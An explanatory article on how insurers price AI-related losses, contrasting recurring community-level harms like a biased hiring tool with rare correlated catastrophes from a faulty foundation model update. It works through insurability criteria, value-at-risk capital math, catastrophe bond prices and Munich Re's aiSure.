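# How insurers price AI harms: ongoing harm to communities and rare catastrophic losses

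## Two kinds of AI loss and the basics of insurance

AI insurance protects a firm against the cost of harm that artificial intelligence systems cause, either to the firm's own business or to other people who then claim against it. Some of this protection comes from policies that name AI, but much of it comes from older policies that cover cyberattacks or professional mistakes and don't mention AI. The insurer has to price the risk before anything goes wrong, so it has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. AI produces both frequent, small losses and rare, very large ones. Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

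A retail chain uses software to screen job applications. Each week 1,000 people over fifty apply, and the software rejects ten who would have been interviewed under a fair review, or 520 a year. If the lost chance of a job is worth $4,000 on average, the harm comes to about $2 million a year. Nobody explains the decision to these applicants, and few of them can find out that the software treated them worse than younger applicants.

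In the other case, the loss happens in one day. A foundation model provider (a company whose general-purpose AI model other firms build on) releases a faulty update. Within hours, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) at 10,000 businesses begin to corrupt orders, payments and customer records. Each business loses $3 million on average before engineers withdraw the update, for a total of $30 billion. Ordinary software has already caused losses close to this size. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the US losses at some tens of billions of dollars. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of foundation model deployments, according to the same paper.

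The hiring tool causes *community-level harm*, which is harm from AI that falls repeatedly on an identifiable group and is usually small for each person and often unnoticed. Tenants rejected by a screening program and residents near a data centre can also suffer it. The faulty update causes a *catastrophic loss*, which in insurance means a rare event costing roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without overwhelming them. They call the risk societal-scale above about $50 billion, so a *societal-scale loss* is a catastrophe too large for private insurers. They compare it to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost the United States roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at $20 trillion. Writers on AI policy often reserve "catastrophic risk" for disasters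 of this largest kind, so an insurer and a policy analyst who both use the phrase may mean losses that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Frequency and size

Actuaries, who estimate future losses for insurers, commonly sort risks by how often claims arrive and how much each one costs. AI losses can be sorted the same way. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024) describes what insurers want from each combination of frequency and cost.

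| | Small loss each time | Very large loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | The hiring tool. Insurers like this pattern, provided that claims actually arrive. | Repeated attacks that disable a widely used model. No insurer could cover these at a profit. |
| **Rare** | A chatbot misquotes a refund policy to one customer. Most firms simply pay. | The one-day failure. Insurers will cover such events up to a point. |

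A harm's place on the grid depends on whose losses one counts. The hiring tool causes applicants a stream of small losses, but the chain's insurer may see no claims for years and then face a single class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people). Selby uses the insurer's perspective and places systematically discriminatory answers from one firm's AI tool at low claim volume and medium total value, a "manageable" risk. This rating reflects what the insurer would pay and doesn't measure the harm to the people affected.

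At the opposite extreme, Selby imagines a failure that harms 20 million people, a fifth of an assumed 100 million ChatGPT users. With an average insured loss of $10,000, the total would be $200 billion. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a loss that any household policy could cover becomes societal in scale when 20 million people suffer it at once.

### How insurance works

An insurer takes many uncertain losses and turns them into a fairly predictable total. Suppose that each of *n* firms has a 1 percent chance in any year of losing $100,000, and that one firm's loss has no bearing on another's. The *expected loss*, the average yearly cost of claims, is $1,000 per firm. The actual average will differ from year to year, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is

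$100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ *n*).

With 100 firms this comes to about $995, almost as much as the expected loss itself, so the insurer could easily face double the claims it planned for. With 10,000 firms it falls to about $100. This is the law of large numbers. According to the textbook chapter *The Insurance Solution and Institutions*, the more exposures an insurer holds, the lower its risk of misjudging future losses.

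This result depends on the firms' losses being independent. If one fault strikes all 10,000 firms in the same year, once a century, the expected loss is still $1,000 per firm per year. But the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth, and insuring more firms only increases the loss in that year.

The *premium*, or price of the policy, is the expected loss plus a loading for expenses, profit, uncertainty and the cost of capital. The policyholder pays the *deductible* before the insurer pays anything, and the *policy limit* caps the insurer's payment, usually across all claims in a year. With a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million, a $3 million claim costs the policyholder $100,000 and the insurer $2.9 million. A $30 million claim leaves the policyholder owing about $25 million, and if it cannot pay, the claimants are not fully compensated.

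Insurers buy their own insurance, called *reinsurance*, which Cutler and Zeckhauser describe in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* as a way to pass on risks that are too large for an insurer to carry comfortably. It can cover a whole class of policies or one unusually large policy, and it spreads a loss across more companies without reducing the total. Insurers use it most where they fear many claims at once, as in cyber insurance. According to Selby, they passed more than 45 percent of their cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2021, far more than in other lines of business.

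For AI, the most important distinction is between *first-party cover*, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, and *liability cover*, which pays when other people hold the policyholder legally responsible for harming them. In the one-day failure, a business with first-party cover could claim for its corrupted records and lost trade if the policy covered that cause. The retail chain would claim on liability cover if rejected applicants sued.

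Under liability cover, the firm that may cause the harm buys the policy. The chain chooses the limit and pays the premium to protect its own finances. The applicants have no say in the terms and probably do not know that the policy exists. The policy pays them only if they bring a claim and win or settle. If none of the 520 sues, the hiring tool costs the insurer nothing, and the part of the premium meant to cover that cost is also zero, but the applicants still lose $2 million a year.

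The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise a firm's demand for cover, and the association infers that businesses mainly want protection against large losses. The survey covered failures in the firms' own use of AI, so it provides little direct evidence about harm to outsiders. Still, a firm that accepts small recurring losses to its own business is unlikely to pay extra to insure against similar losses to other people.

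Two problems affect every kind of cover. *Moral hazard* is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a chain with generous cover may put off testing its hiring software. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of riskier customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If a careful firm has an expected loss of $10,000 and a careless one $50,000, charging both $30,000 drives the careful firm away and leaves the insurer with a customer whose expected loss exceeds its premium. The Geneva Association found a hint of this in its survey, in which firms that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance than others.

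### Berliner's criteria of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Insurers and scholars have since applied them to cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics. Selby and the Geneva Association count nine criteria. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out legal permissibility and compresses the remaining eight to six. The table uses all nine, and its verdicts are matters of judgement.

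| Criterion | What it requires | Hiring tool | One-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance and independently | Strained: the same error recurs weekly | Fails: one fault hits 10,000 firms |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Met | Fails |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per event | Met | Fails: $30 billion per event |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate from | Strained: many errors, few claims | Fails: almost no history |
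| Information asymmetry | The buyer knows little that the insurer does not | Fails: the insurer cannot see the error rate | Strained: the insurer may not know which model a client relies on |
| Premium | Adequate for the insurer, affordable for the buyer | Met | Fails: the price must pay for capital that sits idle most years |
| Coverage limits | High enough to be worth buying | Met | Fails: insurers offer far less than the possible loss |
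| Public policy | Consistent with social values | Strained: cover may soften the penalty for discrimination | Met |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover, and its terms are clear | Strained: the rules are still changing | Strained: several firms may share the blame |

The hiring tool meets the size requirements for insurance, but the insurer usually cannot measure its error rate. The employer or its software supplier could, while applicants see only their own rejections. The one-day failure has nearly the opposite problem. It may be accidental, and everyone may acknowledge it within the hour, but the losses are too large and shared by too many policyholders for a pool of premiums to absorb.

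Leung and colleagues scored two very similar risks and also found that they fail in different ways. They rate algorithmic bias as insurable if the policyholder has controls in place, but have doubts about how well insurers can assess it, how independent the losses are and whether the price would work. Dependence on a few foundation models fails their tests of independence, bounded loss and economic feasibility. Their rating of bias is somewhat more favorable than the table's because their six criteria don't list information asymmetry separately, which is where the hiring tool scores worst, and because they treat bias as sufficiently random and unintended. That treatment is fair while the employer is unaware of the fault, but if the rejections continue after an audit or a complaint has revealed it, they look less and less accidental.

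The Geneva Association applied all nine criteria to generative AI as a whole. Its most serious objections all concern the actuarial criteria, the first five in the table. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's summary of the work, lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three that stand out.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports the same assessment in two incompatible ways. Its key judgments list loss frequency instead of average loss among the failed criteria and describe the remaining six as at risk. Its detailed discussion lists average loss as a failure and describes five of the other criteria as under strain and one as satisfied. The detailed discussion is more reliable on the failures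 because it matches the association's summary, and because the association expects in its full report that generative AI losses will become frequent enough for insurers within the medium term.

On average loss, CSIS argues that a single type of failure, confidently producing false content, has cost from 812 Canadian dollars, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The comparison is loose because a copyright dispute is not a case of false output. Without the settlement, the top of the range is a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. A court may award much less than the claimant demanded, but an insurer trying to set a premium for "false output" would still have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

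The evidence for information asymmetry is firmer. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it when they write policies.

Experts disagree about how much a failed criterion matters. Selby considers a risk probably uninsurable unless it meets all nine. Trout and colleagues place insurability on a spectrum that depends partly on how much risk an insurer is willing to take. The spectrum is the better description, since several insurers already sell some cover for generative AI even though it fails some of Berliner's criteria. The Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

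The association's ratings also don't apply directly to the hiring tool. The association finds that traditional AI, which sorts or predicts within a narrow task, fits Berliner's criteria much better than generative AI does, because its errors are easier to predict and courts have more precedents to go on. Software that only scores applications is traditional AI, but a newer tool built on a language model may not be. The association also studied only risks to businesses, so it counts a rejected applicant's loss only when that loss costs the employer or the software supplier money.

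## How a premium is calculated for frequent and for rare losses

A premium has to cover the claims of an average year and leave the insurer able to pay in a bad one, so two risks with the same expected loss can carry very different premiums. Suppose two books (a book is an insurer's set of similar policies) each have 10,000 policies and an expected loss of $1,000 per policy per year.

In book A, every policy has a 5 percent chance each year of a $20,000 claim, and the claims are independent. AI tools that occasionally give a customer costly wrong advice might produce claims like these. Book B covers a fault in an AI model that all 10,000 policyholders depend on. The fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year and would cost every policyholder $1 million.

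### The parts of a premium

For one of *n* similar policies, the expected loss and the loadings for expenses and capital add up as follows:

premium = E[*L*] ÷ *n* + *e* + *r* × *K* ÷ *n*.

Here *L* is the book's total claims in a year, E[*L*] is their average, *e* is the expense per policy, *K* is the capital the insurer holds against the book, and *r* is the yearly return shareholders require on that capital. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits of a risk portfolio* (2013) builds its "technical premium" from the same parts. Expenses, which include selling policies, assessing applicants and handling claims, come to $250 per policy in both invented books.

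Capital is money an insurer holds to pay claims beyond those it expects. *Time-Consistent Actuarial Valuations* (2011) describes it as a buffer that the insurer borrows from its shareholders. Each year the insurer owes them a percentage of the buffer, like interest on a loan, whether or not it needs the buffer that year. In the example the rate is 10 percent, on top of whatever the buffer earns in safe investments.

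### Value at risk and tail value at risk

To choose *K*, the insurer has to decide how bad a year it wants to survive. The usual measure is *value at risk*, the amount that a year's claims will stay within at a chosen level of confidence, α:

VaR_α(*L*) = the smallest amount *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α.

When α is 99.5 percent, claims exceed the value at risk in at most one year in 200. The European Union's Solvency II rules set insurers' capital requirements at this level. Premiums already cover the expected loss, so the capital needed is VaR_α(*L*) − E[*L*].

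Book A's claims average $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of

$20,000 × √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ $0.44 million.

With this many independent policies, total claims closely follow a bell curve, and the 1-in-200 point lies about 2.58 standard deviations above the average. The value at risk is therefore about $11.1 million and the capital about $1.1 million, or $112 per policy. At 10 percent a year, that capital costs $11 per policy. The total premium is $1,261, nearly all of which pays for claims and expenses.

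A wrong estimate is a bigger danger to book A than bad luck. If the true chance of a claim is 6 percent, average claims rise to $12 million, and an ordinary year uses up all the capital. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same error affects every policy. So an insurer with little experience of AI claims has good reason to add a loading for uncertainty, which could easily exceed the $11 for capital.

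Value at risk marks the point where the worst years begin, but it doesn't measure how bad they get. *Tail value at risk*, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, takes the average over them:

TVaR_α(*L*) = 1 ÷ (1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(*L*) d*u*, with *u* running from α to 1.

At 99.5 percent, this is the average cost of the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes. The two measures are nearly equal for book A but differ by $2 billion for book B.

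| Claims in one year | Book A | Book B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $0.44 million | $316 million |
| Value at risk, 99.5 percent | $11.1 million | $0 |
| Tail value at risk, 99.5 percent | $11.3 million | $2 billion |
| Largest possible total | $200 million | $10 billion |

### Why a 1-in-200 test misses book B

Book B has no claims in 99.9 percent of years. The smallest amount that covers at least 99.5 percent of years is therefore zero, so an insurer could pass a 1-in-200 test without holding any capital for this book. Even a 1-in-1,000 test would require none. At 1 in 1,001, the value at risk jumps to $10 billion.

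Real capital tests use levels that would miss an event this rare. The Geneva Association (2024) cites an estimate by CyberCube, a cyber risk modeling firm, that insurers would need $121 billion of capital to manage a 1-in-250-year loss on US cyber policies, several times their estimated capital at the time. Yet a 1-in-250 test would also put book B at zero.

Tail value at risk does reflect the event. The worst 0.5 percent of outcomes consists of a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.4 percent chance of losing nothing, which averages $2 billion. But an insurer that held $2 billion could pay only 20 percent of the losses if the fault occurred. Some texts define the measure as the average of all losses above the value at risk. The two definitions agree for a smooth distribution of losses, but the second gives $10 billion for book B. An insurer therefore needs to know which definition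 its model uses.

The insurer needs $10 billion to pay every claim in full. The part of its premiums that covers expected losses supplies $10 million, and capital has to supply the other $9.99 billion. At 10 percent, the capital costs $999 million a year, or $99,900 per policy, which brings the premium to about $101,000. If the insurer could also use the capital charge to pay claims, the premium would fall to about $92,000. Either way, the premium is around a tenth of the amount insured, and few businesses would pay that every year for protection against a loss they expect once in a thousand years.

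An insurer that ignored the capital needed to pay claims in full could charge $1,250, which covers the expected loss and expenses. It would report a $10 million profit in every year without the fault, and it would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one. A competitor that charged enough to pay in full would lose its customers long before anyone learned which price was right. If the fault occurred after ten good years, the cheaper insurer would have about $100 million to pay $10 billion of claims, even if it had saved all its profit.

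### Sharing capital across unrelated risks

The same $10 billion can also back other risks. Suppose a reinsurer covers 100 books of the same size and shape as book B, each against a different, unrelated event, such as a hurricane, an earthquake or the model fault. The reinsurer keeps enough money to pay for one event, and all the policyholders share the cost. The table leaves out expenses.

| Unrelated books sharing $10 billion | Capital charge per policy | Expected loss plus capital charge | Yearly chance of two or more events |
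|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,900 | $100,900 | None |
| 10 | $9,900 | $10,900 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | $900 | $1,900 | About 1 in 216 |

With 100 books, the price falls to 1.9 times the expected loss. The reinsurer passes a 1-in-200 test, this time holding enough money to pay for one event, but if two happened in one year, it could pay only half of what it owed. If it held $20 billion, enough for two events, the capital charge would rise to $1,900 per policy and the yearly chance of a shortfall would drop to about 1 in 6,600.

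This saving depends on the events being unrelated and shrinks if they share even some causes. A large reinsurer that already covers storms and earthquakes could add the model fault fairly cheaply. A specialist AI insurer would find it harder because its other policies may depend on the same few foundation model providers.

### What catastrophe cover costs in practice

Catastrophe bonds provide a public record of such prices. Investors put up the full cover in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. In return they receive interest on their money plus a yearly payment called the *spread*. The *multiple* is the spread divided by the expected loss, and it corresponds to the 1.9 and 100.9 for the invented books.

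Artemis, a trade publication that tracks these deals, reports in its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) that the average multiple was 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, down from 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023. Prices are now low by historical standards. Artemis also reports figures from Lane Financial that put multiples at the end of 2025 at or below the bottom of their range over the previous 25 years.

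Prices were much higher when the market was young. In 1997 the American insurer USAA bought $400 million of hurricane cover from bond investors, who received 5.76 percent a year against an expected loss of 0.63 percent. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot 1999) calculates that this price was 9.1 times the expected loss. In 1996 the California Earthquake Authority had agreed to pay a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway 6.3 times the expected loss. Froot found such prices puzzling because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the rest of an investor's wealth, so in a perfect market the price should be close to the expected loss. Froot considered eight explanations and found two most convincing, the difficulty of raising capital and the market power of reinsurers. The timing of price changes fits this view. Between 1992 and 1993, after Hurricane Andrew, reinsurance premiums rose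 by an amount equal to three times the expected loss, and it is hard to believe that the underlying risk had changed that much.

Cyberattacks are probably a closer guide to AI than hurricanes. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports figures from the rating agency AM Best for recent cyber bonds. The latest from the insurer Beazley had multiples of 5.1–8.5, down from 10.5–11.3 in 2024, while the average for property bonds in 2025 was 2.97. AM Best sees signs that investors' extra charge for an unfamiliar risk is shrinking, perhaps because insurers have explained their policies and models more openly. A first AI bond might well start with a similar surcharge.

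These averages are for events much more likely than book B's. The average bond from the second quarter of 2026 had an expected loss of about 2.9 percent of its size, compared with 0.1 percent for book B. A hurricane bond that the Florida insurer Mangrove sold in May 2026, in four classes of notes, is a closer match. Its prices and expected losses come from Artemis' *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond*.

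| Notes | Expected loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C | 2.59% | 8.0% | 3.1 |
| Class B | 1.71% | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| Class A | 1.10% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
| Class D | 0.13% | 6.0% | 46 |

When Mangrove first offered the Class D notes, they had a 0.42 percent chance of losing any money in a year, Artemis reported. That is less than 1 in 200, so a 1-in-200 test would have shown no loss on them, yet investors wanted to be paid 46 times the expected loss to hold them. The multiple may be high partly because Class D covers a year's accumulated storm losses, while the other classes cover single storms. But Froot also found that in traditional reinsurance, the least likely layers of loss had the highest multiples.

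Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, explain it with a simple equation. They studied 115 bonds from 1998 to 2008, each covering a single type of disaster in one region, and found that a straight line described the prices well:

spread = constant + loss multiplier × expected loss,

with every term as a percentage of the cover. For US windstorms the constant was 3.33 percent and the loss multiplier 2.40. An expected loss of 5 percent would give a spread of 15.3 percent, about three times the expected loss. At 0.1 percent, the spread would be 3.57 percent, almost 36 times the expected loss, and nearly all of it would come from the constant.

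Bodoff and Gan interpret the constant as the return that investors require on capital they could lose. Their results support this interpretation. The constant was highest for US windstorms and Californian earthquakes, where investors already had the most at stake, and lowest for risks that helped to diversify a portfolio, such as Australian earthquakes. They suggest, more tentatively, that the loss multiplier compensates for uncertainty about the expected loss.

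The equation gives a rough market price for book B. If investors treated the model fault like a US windstorm, each policy would cost about $35,700 a year. If they treated it like a diversifying earthquake, with a constant of 1.26 percent and a loss multiplier of 1.60, it would cost about $14,200. At Class D's 6 percent of cover, it would cost $60,000. All these figures are well below the $100,000 for an insurer that funds book B alone, but they are probably too low for AI because they come from disasters with established computer models and from much smaller deals. Book B's $10 billion is close to the $11.3 billion that the entire catastrophe bond market raised in its record second quarter of 2026.

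### A premium formula for AI

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for pricing cover for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation-risk loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

*Severity* is the average cost of an incident, *probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and *exposure* is the amount of use. Insurers commonly estimate exposure from a firm's size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues prefer to measure it directly, for example by the number of requests the firm sends to a model. Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected loss. If an incident costs $20,000 and occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and the agent performs 5,000 tasks a year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, the same as for a policy in book A.

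Measuring exposure well also makes prices fairer, because under a flat price light users of AI subsidize heavy ones. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated a portfolio of AI agents in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* and found that a single price per product overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

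The *system specifications* factor raises or lowers the price according to the agent's design and safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurers, which give discounts of up to 25 percent for strong security, and nuclear insurers, whose premiums vary by up to about 40 percent depending on engineering reports. The *sector* factor adjusts the price for the industry where the agent is used, since a mistake in financial services can cost more than the same mistake in retail stock control. With a 25 percent discount for safeguards and a 20 percent surcharge for finance, the $1,000 becomes $900.

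The *accumulation-risk loading* accounts for the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. For a book like A it could be as low as 1.01, which brings the price to $909. Dividing by 1 minus the *profit margin* then makes profit a fixed share of the premium. With a 10 percent margin, the premium is $1,010. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so an insurer would have to add one or widen the margin to cover expenses.

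### Whether a multiplier can represent book B

Severity, probability and exposure give $1,000 for a policy in either book, so the accumulation-risk loading has to account for almost the entire difference in price. It can do so in a narrow sense, because a loading of 100.9 turns $1,000 into the $100,900 that an insurer needs, before expenses, to fund book B alone. Using the profit margin instead would require a margin of 99 percent. But the right loading depends on the insurer's other business as much as on the policy. It is 10.9 for an insurer with ten unrelated books and 1.9 for one with a hundred.

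The loading also has to change whenever the expected loss does. If new evidence halves the chance of the fault, to 1 in 2,000 a year, the expected loss drops to $500. But the insurer still needs almost $10 billion, so the correct price falls only from $100,900 to $100,450. A fixed loading of 100.9 would reduce the price to $50,450, about half the correct price.

Discounts create a similar error. A firm that gets 25 percent off for its safeguards would save about $25,000 on a book B policy, because the formula applies the discount to the capital charge as well as the rest of the premium. The saving makes sense if the safeguards limit the damage from the shared fault, as a backup model from another provider might. If they only reduce the firm's everyday mistakes, the insurer needs as much capital as before but collects a quarter less to pay for it.

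Trout and colleagues call their formula schematic and acknowledge that accumulation risk is the most uncertain part of the price. They think this risk is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly. Insurers now limit it by refusing to cover large outages at model providers and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. While those restrictions hold, most of book B stays out of the policy and a modest multiplier is a reasonable approximation. An insurer that wanted to cover the fault would do better to follow Bodoff and Gan and add a capital charge after applying the other factors, based on the policy limit and the rest of its business.

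Xu and colleagues add a separate term for extreme losses. They set the premium at (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR at the 95 percent level, where CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes, and θ and λ are loadings that the insurer chooses. This formula can still fail to distinguish rare, large losses from frequent, smaller ones if the insurer calculates CVaR one policy at a time. For a policy in book A, the worst 5 percent of outcomes are all $20,000 claims. For a policy in book B, they consist of a 0.1 percent chance of losing $1 million and a 4.9 percent chance of losing nothing, which also averages $20,000. Both policies would therefore have the same premium, whatever the values of θ and λ.

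The difference appears only when the insurer looks at the whole book. Xu and colleagues show this with a portfolio that a common event strikes with probability *q*. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average loss with the event − average loss without it)².

For book B, the square root of this is about $31,600 per policy, whether the insurer has 10,000 policies or 10 million. The equivalent for book A is $44 with 10,000 policies and keeps falling as the book grows. Xu and colleagues conclude that even insurers that price individual customers precisely need policy limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a government backstop for the losses that customers share.

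## Estimating how often AI fails, and at what cost, without a long claims record

A car insurer can set next year's premium from past accidents because cars and drivers change slowly. AI agents change much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold in three years. Customers also change how they use AI. A firm may start the policy year with a chatbot that answers questions and end it with one that issues refunds.

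Claims also arrive late, and many never become public because they settle out of court. Lawsuits often end months or years after the incident, and a faulty agent's errors may go unnoticed because its answers are plausible and nobody checks them. By the time an insurer has a useful number of claims about a model, most of the insurer's customers may have replaced that model.

The insurer still has to estimate how often a system fails, what a failure costs and how much the customer uses it. Trout and colleagues would take these figures from tests, usage records and the cost of similar accidents that didn't involve AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm. The coauthors include academics, as well as employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

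### Substitutes for claims data

A *performance evaluation* tests the system on tasks like those it will be used for and counts the failures. If an agent gives wrong financial advice in 12 of 2,000 simulated conversations, the estimated failure rate is 0.6 percent. Published benchmarks are less useful for pricing because they compare models on standard tasks, and two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates depending on their safeguards, instructions and data.

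Showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. So 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 15 failures a year for an agent that performs 5,000 tasks a year. An insurer would need about 300,000 clean tests to support the rate used in the previous section's pricing example, one incident per 100,000 tasks.

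Trout and colleagues recommend estimating the upper range of costs through *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system cause harm. Suppose an agent has access to 50,000 customer records, and the testers trick it into revealing 2,000. At an assumed cost of $150 per record, the loss is $300,000. This is only the worst loss that one team managed to cause, although Trout and colleagues describe such results as a bound on the worst losses. A more skilled attacker might obtain all 50,000, at a cost of $7.5 million. The insurer should therefore consider what the agent could reach as well as what the testers took.

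Insurers can measure exposure from usage records, but it can jump when a firm moves from a pilot project to full use. An insurer that sets the price during the pilot may be covering many times the expected activity a few months later.

For the cost of an ordinary failure, insurers can often borrow from older kinds of claim. A chatbot that leaks personal data or defames someone causes much the same legal expense as an employee who does so. Where no such claims exist, an insurer can build up the cost from its parts. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, do this for software that diagnoses COVID-19. A healthy patient who tests positive has to isolate and work from home, at a cost of

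share of productivity lost × daily pay × days of isolation.

Ge and Zhu, of New York University, put the productivity lost to isolation at 20 percent. With pay of $200 a day and ten days of isolation, each false alarm costs $400. A missed infection has a different cost, and making the software more sensitive reduces missed infections but causes more false alarms. An insurer therefore needs both error rates, since a single accuracy figure could hide a shift from the cheaper error to the more expensive one. The software's speed can also increase losses. In one comparison Ge and Zhu cite, AI read a scan in 0.74 minutes and doctors took 3.62, so a faulty machine could misdiagnose almost five times as many patients in the same time.

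### Updating an estimate with a few failures

Once the system is in use, the insurer can combine its first estimate with what happens. Suppose tests and expert judgment suggest a failure rate of 1 percent, and the insurer trusts this figure as much as it would trust 200 observed tasks. The customer then reports five failures in 300 tasks, a rate of 1.67 percent. A standard Bayesian calculation treats the first estimate as two failures in 200 tasks and adds the new data:

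(2 + 5) ÷ (200 + 300) = 1.4 percent.

The new data account for 300 of the 500 tasks, so actuaries would give them a *credibility* of 60 percent. If each failure costs $2,000, the expected loss rises from $20 to $28 per task.

A new model version makes the old evidence less relevant. The insurer might keep 1.4 percent as its starting point but give it the weight of only 50 tasks. If the new version then fails twice in its first 50 tasks, the estimate rises to 2.7 percent. With the old evidence at full weight, the estimate would rise only to 1.6 percent, which would be a slow reaction if the new version really is worse. But the lighter weighting also makes the price more sensitive to luck. A version that still fails 1.4 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of failing at least twice in 50 tasks. The insurer has to judge how different the new version is to decide how much to discount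 the old evidence.

### From test to price: Munich Re's aiSure

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its aiSure policies cover payments that an AI supplier owes its customers under a guarantee, a firm's own losses from AI it uses, and legal liability. In *Insuring AI*, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel (2023) compares a model to a portfolio of predictions with a known error rate. The insurer covers errors above the expected number, much as a reinsurer covers an insurer's claims above the expected level.

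Carrier Management (2022) reports that TWAICE, a Munich Re customer, makes software that estimates the health of electric car batteries without manual testing. TWAICE guarantees its estimates to car manufacturers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re first reviews how the supplier built, monitors and updates the model, then uses past performance data to estimate the chance of failure. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this second step and also uses battery health as an example. Four of the paper's six authors work for Munich Re and the other two for the University of Oxford.

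The method needs a *calibration set*, which here would consist of batteries that the model has not seen in training and whose true health is known. The insurer compares each estimate with the true value and counts the errors larger than the guarantee allows. In the simplest case, with *k* such errors among *n* batteries, the estimated failure rate is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

With 19 large errors among 999 batteries, the estimated failure rate is 2 percent. Singh and colleagues prove that the estimate is, on average, no lower than the true rate. The proof doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular pattern, which is useful to an insurer that covers many kinds of model. It does assume that the calibration batteries are representative of those in use, or that the insurer corrects for the difference.

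To illustrate how an insurer turns the failure rate into a price, suppose the supplier assesses 10,000 batteries a year and each bad estimate costs its customers $2,000. At a 2 percent failure rate, the supplier expects 200 bad estimates a year. It guarantees no more than 250, and the insurer pays $2,000 for each bad estimate above 250.

If the rate stays at 2 percent and the errors are independent, the chance of more than 250 bad estimates is less than 1 in 1,000. But suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rate will double for the whole year. If it doubled, the supplier would produce about 400 bad estimates and the insurer would owe $300,000. The expected loss is therefore about $30,000, almost all of it from the risk that the model gets worse. Paying for every bad estimate, rather than only those above 250, would cost the insurer an average of $440,000.

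This is why the review of monitoring matters. If the supplier notices that the rate has doubled and fixes the model within two months, the year's total is only about 233, and the insurer will usually owe nothing. Munich Re says the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

The contract also has to define a failure. In Munich Re's example of a bank that uses AI to value homes, the insurance covers mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Another customer, Barker, values luxury goods used as loan collateral and pays the difference if its valuation is wrong, so the contract determines the cost of each error. The insurer Mosaic, in partnership with aiSure, offers up to €15 million of cover and, according to The Royal Gazette, sets a separate accuracy threshold for each model and guarantee. Such terms make claims easier to settle than a negligence dispute,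 but they cover only the failures that the parties thought to measure.

### When a good test result misleads

Conditions in real use may differ from those in the test. Suppose a tenth of the calibration batteries come from hot climates, where the model fails 8 percent of the time, and the rest come from mild climates, where it fails 1 percent of the time. The average failure rate in the test is 1.7 percent. If half of the supplier's customers are in hot climates, the true rate is 4.5 percent.

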